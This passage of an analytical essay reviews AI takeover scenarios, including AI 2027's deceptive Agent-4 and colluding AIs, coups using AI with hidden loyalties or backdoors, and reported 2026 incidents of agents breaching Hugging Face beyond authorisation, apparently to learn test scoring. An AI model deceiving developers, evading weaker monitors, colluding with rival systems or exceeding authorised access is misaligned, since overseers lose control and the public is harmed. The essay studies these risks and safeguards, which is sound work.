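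Personal advisers would also do little about problems that people understand but can't solve alone. If every defence minister's AI warned that automating the army was dangerous for everyone, each minister might still fear being the only one to stop. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades but have responded slowly. AI might help governments negotiate and enforce a treaty, which would help more than further warnings.

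### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario from a sociologist's point of view. He says that its feedback loops all make matters worse and that its people hardly react. In reality, lost jobs can lead to strikes, and strikes to new laws. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023.

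Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party controls both AI companies and public debate. These differences make the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely. He expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it, so he predicts conflict, but not necessarily a victory for AI's opponents.

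His examples support both sides. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters won some protections, but the studios still needed them to write. Strikes may be most effective before automation has gone very far, when many workers don't yet see a reason to strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with AI could predict unrest and stop it before it spread.

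Voters and courts don't need economic leverage in the same way. A court can strike down a law even if the people who brought the case pay no tax. The Australian and Dutch scandals give some reason for hope, since both governments eventually changed course. But a ruling against an agency's software might be very hard to carry out if the agency had already dismissed the people who could do the work by hand.

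Institutions have also survived a lot of automation. Tractors, telephones and computers replaced workers, but people moved to other jobs and workers' share of American output stayed roughly the same. Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI being different. They think earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could eventually do almost any mental work, including any new jobs that appear.

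Armies provide a better test, because states did stop needing so many soldiers. Britain, the United States and France ended conscription between 1960 and 2001, and none took the vote away from the young men they no longer called up. Mass military service may have helped people win political rights, but it does not seem necessary for keeping them. The test is incomplete, however, because professional soldiers are still citizens who can refuse an order.

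### Measuring and preventing it

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of output separately from that of labour and capital, and to track how many major business decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring how complicated laws are, how far courts, ministries and security services rely on AI, and how much elections still affect outcomes. The complexity of laws is a poor indicator, because most people couldn't understand tax codes long before AI. The effect of elections is the most important of these measures and the hardest to estimate. Researchers could begin by comparing how much budgets change now when a new party takes office with how much they did in earlier decades.

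*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests looking at individuals as well. It studies conversations in which a chatbot may distort someone's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. It also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could spread if they work faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. Regular studies of real conversations might detect this earlier than economic statistics would.

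Agencies could test their dependence on an AI system by switching it off for a week each year. If staff can still pay pensions, even if more slowly, the government can realistically choose whether to keep the system. If they can't, the government can no longer rely on its legal right to remove it.

The proposed remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and laws and official documents that people can understand. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies and governments will try to get around it. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that largely accepts their argument, identifies no good solution either and describes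 all the known options as horrible.

They also recommend taxing AI revenue to pay for redistribution, which fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument because the tax would make the state depend on AI companies instead of workers. *Position* (2026) has the same problem. It warns that governments funded by AI will lose interest in their citizens, yet it proposes funding them partly through a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Its argument for acting early is more convincing, since governments have more reason to share the gains while they still need workers.

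Part of the profits could go directly to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a country could give every citizen shares in its AI companies. People would then have income that didn't depend on a minister's approval, although a parliament could still tax or confiscate the shares. Ownership might also lose its value. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's warning that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution, despite owning a great deal when it began. Citizens would be safer if the constitution protected their shares and the shares carried voting rights. A government that gets 60 per cent of its revenue from wages has good reason to agree to such terms. If that share fell to 10 per cent, citizens might have only their votes to bargain with.

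## Scenarios of a sudden or hidden takeover of government

Citizens can use their wages and votes as bargaining power only if they notice in time that their influence is shrinking. Two works from April 2025 describe losses of control that could take a year or two instead of decades. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems with goals of their own come to run the United States through its officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how a few people could seize a country with AI that does exactly what they tell it to.

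### Officials and their adviser in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, wrote the scenario "AI 2027" with a team. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models, called Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of the company's research.

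By August 2027 in the story, the president, who is used to people flattering and then betraying him, worries that the AIs may be doing the same. He asks whether it is safe to connect them to military command. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively and they are fully obedient. Few people outside the company and the top of the administration know what the newest models can do, so hardly anyone could contradict this answer.

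In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee can question the worried researchers and their critics, and it can stop the model. But it can't determine the model's goals, because a trustworthy model and one waiting for a chance to act against its developers could behave the same way in every available test. The weaker models that monitor Agent-4 can't follow its reasoning either.

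DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause would shrink OpenBrain's lead, while the danger is still only suspected. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A month later the lead has grown to three months, and China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. Checking Agent-4 had seemed too risky when the lead was short, but now it seems unnecessary, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

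Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims. By December, cabinet members, generals and powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5, and most people with access spend hours doing so every day. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and plays down arguments against its own interests. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately don't give it the power to talk anyone into anything, and they think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The leaders' reliance on Agent-5 is one of the more believable parts of the story, since some real leaders already consult far less capable chatbots.

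By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and officials almost always give it. It warns the American military about new Chinese weapons, and the generals overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. The Chinese system makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems later negotiate a peace treaty that serves their own interests instead of their countries', and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone.

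Kokotajlo and colleagues think people probably lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027. At that point in their scenario, Congress is still sitting, the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and no one could name a day on which a coup took place.

### The ending in which people slow down

In the other ending, two committee members change sides and the vote is 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who help establish that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement has to reason in English so people can follow its thinking, although in reality such written reasoning may not reliably show how a model is thinking. The new model makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

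To make up for the loss, the president merges five other American AI projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so none can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

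These logs help protect committee members from one another but do much less to protect the public from the committee. During the 2028 election, voters learn only that a group of national security experts and technocrats is in charge of the AI. The committee gives both parties the same help from the AI, partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. But it also releases a chatbot secretly instructed to make the public feel better about AI. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that the committee must eventually give up its power or use it to subvert democracy, and treats both outcomes as plausible.

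People lose the ability to check the AI in this ending too. By April 2028, AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments that the researchers rely on. The system proves trustworthy only because the story was written that way, much as Asimov's Machines were safe because he stipulated it.

### What has to be true

The catastrophic ending depends on several assumptions, and the story changes a lot if one of them fails.

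| What the story assumes | What would change if it were false |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research and makes it about 50 times faster | Governments would have years to react instead of months |
| Training gives the systems goals that nobody intended | The danger would come from the people giving the orders |
| Nobody can read the systems' reasoning | Researchers would probably discover the problem earlier |
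| China is only months behind, and neither side trusts the other to keep to a pause | The committee could afford to wait for better evidence |
| Officials let the systems into the army and the factories | The systems would need people to carry out their plans |
| The American and Chinese systems cooperate with each other | Each would have a reason to expose the other |

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They say there is no consensus on what goals such systems would have, and that progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. They also say their story would be much more optimistic if the systems still reasoned in mostly accurate English.

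If the six assumptions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be about 12 per cent. That figure isn't a fair estimate of the risk, because the assumptions are connected and a different sequence of events could end just as badly. But it shows why a detailed story can be useful yet unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team accepted this trade-off because vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones let people work through the details.

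### How the forecast has held up

Kokotajlo and Lifland regarded 2027 as roughly the most likely year for AI this capable, though their median estimates were later. In February 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the story's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would take 49 months and end in mid-2029. The project moved the date to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

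OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, while AI's contribution to research software lagged behind the forecast. The race between American companies was also closer than Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected, with the leaders seemingly at most two months apart instead of three to nine.

This is a respectable record, but they graded it themselves, and it covers the easiest part of the forecast. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, while the votes, leaks and treaties come later. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claims about alignment yet, because alignment is still asserted rather than measured. Kokotajlo's political forecasts may also be weaker than his technological ones. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that his 2021 scenario wrongly expected a rise in AI propaganda.

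### A coup that needs fewer people

The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on people wanting power, not on AI developing goals of its own. Some people have always wanted power, and the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful.

The AXRP conversation *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with coups staged without AI, whose leaders need many helpers, any of whom may refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building, but many carried out their orders half-heartedly. Members of parliament got in and voted within hours to end martial law. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials in a coup, and they identify three risk factors.

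The most obvious scenario is AI that is loyal to one leader. A president whose general refuses to fire on protesters has to find another general, but drones that obey only him would carry out the order. He could claim the right to command them as head of the armed forces. If their developers trained them mainly to follow orders, they might obey anything that wasn't flagrantly illegal, and he could invent an emergency to make his order look lawful.

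Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. The people who train a system could make it appear to serve everyone while it secretly favours one of them. The system might then help to build its successors and pass this loyalty on. If the army, the ministries and the opposition all used it, a handful of people could control all three. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted hidden behaviour in language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. Loyalty to a person across many situations would be much more complicated than the behaviour they planted.

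Exclusive access means a small group can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the president's AI adviser runs as 400,000 copies that each think 75 times as fast as a person, roughly equivalent to a staff of 30 million. An opposition leader with last year's model would be at a huge disadvantage in finding allies, planning a campaign or preparing a court case.

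One risk factor can also lead to another. For example, a chief executive with a formal right to instruct a company's AI could order it to make the next version secretly obey him.

### Who is giving the orders?

Suppose a president postpones an election after a cyberattack. He may have asked his AI adviser for an excuse. The AI may instead have persuaded him to postpone it, either for reasons of its own or because it secretly works for an executive at the company that built it. Citizens would see the same announcement in all three cases, and in the last two the president might believe that the decision was his.

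A transcript could show that the AI suggested the delay, but leaders often adopt their advisers' suggestions. Investigators would learn more from what happened when the president rejected the AI's advice on something important, unless he always agreed with it. They could also ask the system the same questions on behalf of the president and his opponent and compare the answers. This might expose a bias towards one of them, but not one that harmed both and helped the executive.

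The difference matters because each case needs a different remedy. Removing the president might restore democracy if he is in charge, but if the AI or the executive is in charge, the next president would inherit the same adviser and might soon make the same decisions.

A coup started by a person could also end with a machine in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with that power, and can't easily use other people to control it. The commenter accepts that if the AI handed the power back, that would be evidence that its alignment was working. But the new ruler might have trouble telling whether the AI had really handed power back or was only letting him feel powerful.

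### When AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites.

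These incidents did not give the agents political power. An agent that breaks into a server can use it until someone stops the agent, but a government needs millions of people to keep following its instructions. The police have to carry out its orders, banks have to process its payments and courts have to accept its decisions. The agents held no office and commanded no armed forces, and there is no public evidence that they were trying to influence a government. OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

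But the attack on Hugging Face is relevant to both scenarios because it shows that hundreds of AI agents can act together beyond what people have authorised, and that their developer may be slow to find out. It also gives some evidence about how companies respond to warnings. OpenAI said in September that it would pause the training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved a planned release because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The fictional OpenBrain did the opposite, though it had only ambiguous evidence, while OpenAI was responding to public incidents.

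### Reasons to doubt a sudden takeover

AI systems depend on people to maintain power stations, produce chips and replace broken equipment, so an AI that turned against people too early would soon stop working. In *AI 2027*, robots take over this physical work. Its appendices describe factories switching to robot production about five times faster than factories switched to weapons in the Second World War, a speed they call a very uncertain guess. Until the robots take over, people could probably still switch off Agent-5, the scenario's AI, so it works through officials instead of attacking them. Physical dependence is a strong reason to doubt an early violent takeover by machines. It is a weaker reason to doubt a human-led coup, which needs enough force to hold a capital city but can leave the usual staff running the power stations.

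Rival AI systems could also make a takeover harder. If several companies are only weeks apart in capability, no one has exclusive access for long, and an opposition party can use one company's model to look for manipulation by another's. The close race in 2025 makes this more plausible, but it also gives each company less time for safety tests. The rival systems might cooperate, as they do in the story, though that would be much harder to arrange among ten systems than between two.

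Institutions may resist more effectively than they do in *AI 2027*, where Congress is furious in October but most of its leading members have access to Agent-5 by December. Even a brilliant lobbyist would struggle to win over 50 state governments, hundreds of judges and a divided Congress in a few months. *AI 2027* partly accepts this in its appendix on who rules the future, which says that Congress could have real influence if the committee were split, because the AIs would not all be working for one side. But a takeover through existing officials avoids much of this resistance, since judges and state governors may see nothing illegal to resist.

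Progress may also be too slow for the story's timetable. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027 and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. The first prediction is still open, but it looks less likely to hold now that OpenAI and Anthropic both say AI does a growing share of their research under human direction. The second already looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face. A delay of several years would give governments time to prepare, but it wouldn't remove the risk factors for a human-led coup.

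### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups and to have the models checked for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, and governments to buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no one person or company can control everything. The appendix on power grabs in *AI 2027* suggests sharing certain capabilities broadly, so that no person or faction has much better AI capabilities than everyone else, and allowing the use of particularly powerful capabilities only while many people are watching. Wider access is also risky, because the same model might help someone make a biological weapon.

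The same appendix proposes training military AI to follow the law, and testing whether anyone can get it to help with a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, the AI could follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave the matter to human soldiers. Staying out works only if enough human soldiers remain to protect parliament. Following the law helps little if a leader has already changed the law or appointed the judges who interpret it.

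As with other tests of AI, a system may pass a check for hidden loyalties only because the auditors didn't try the right situation. Even with shared logs, no committee could read everything that 400,000 fast-thinking copies wrote, so its members would need AI assistants to search the logs. If those assistants were copies of the same system, they might share its hidden loyalty.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single national project have specialised internal auditors, a team that measures catastrophic risk separately from the people managing it, and detailed plans for responding to an attempt by insiders to seize power. Separating measurement from management makes sense because managers have an interest in reporting that the risk is under control. But a single project gives its leaders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and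 those leaders might be able to dismiss the auditors.

The AI Futures Project now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed a version of the plan in which the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither felt it had to race. This addresses the fear behind the fictional 6–4 vote. But *AI 2027* suggests the main obstacle to such an agreement would be political, because each government would suspect the other of cheating and neither would want to appear to give in.

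A more modest plan from the American think tank IFP focuses on preparing for automated AI research and would restrict only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers say they aren't certain the benefits of slowing this work outweigh the disadvantages, particularly if governments regulate it badly.

Even modest measures have met political resistance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that in May 2026 Trump indefinitely postponed an order that would have created government tests for advanced models, after lobbying by Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. The accord offers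 little protection against a president or chief executive who wants to use AI to seize power, because it is voluntary and he could stop complying with it.
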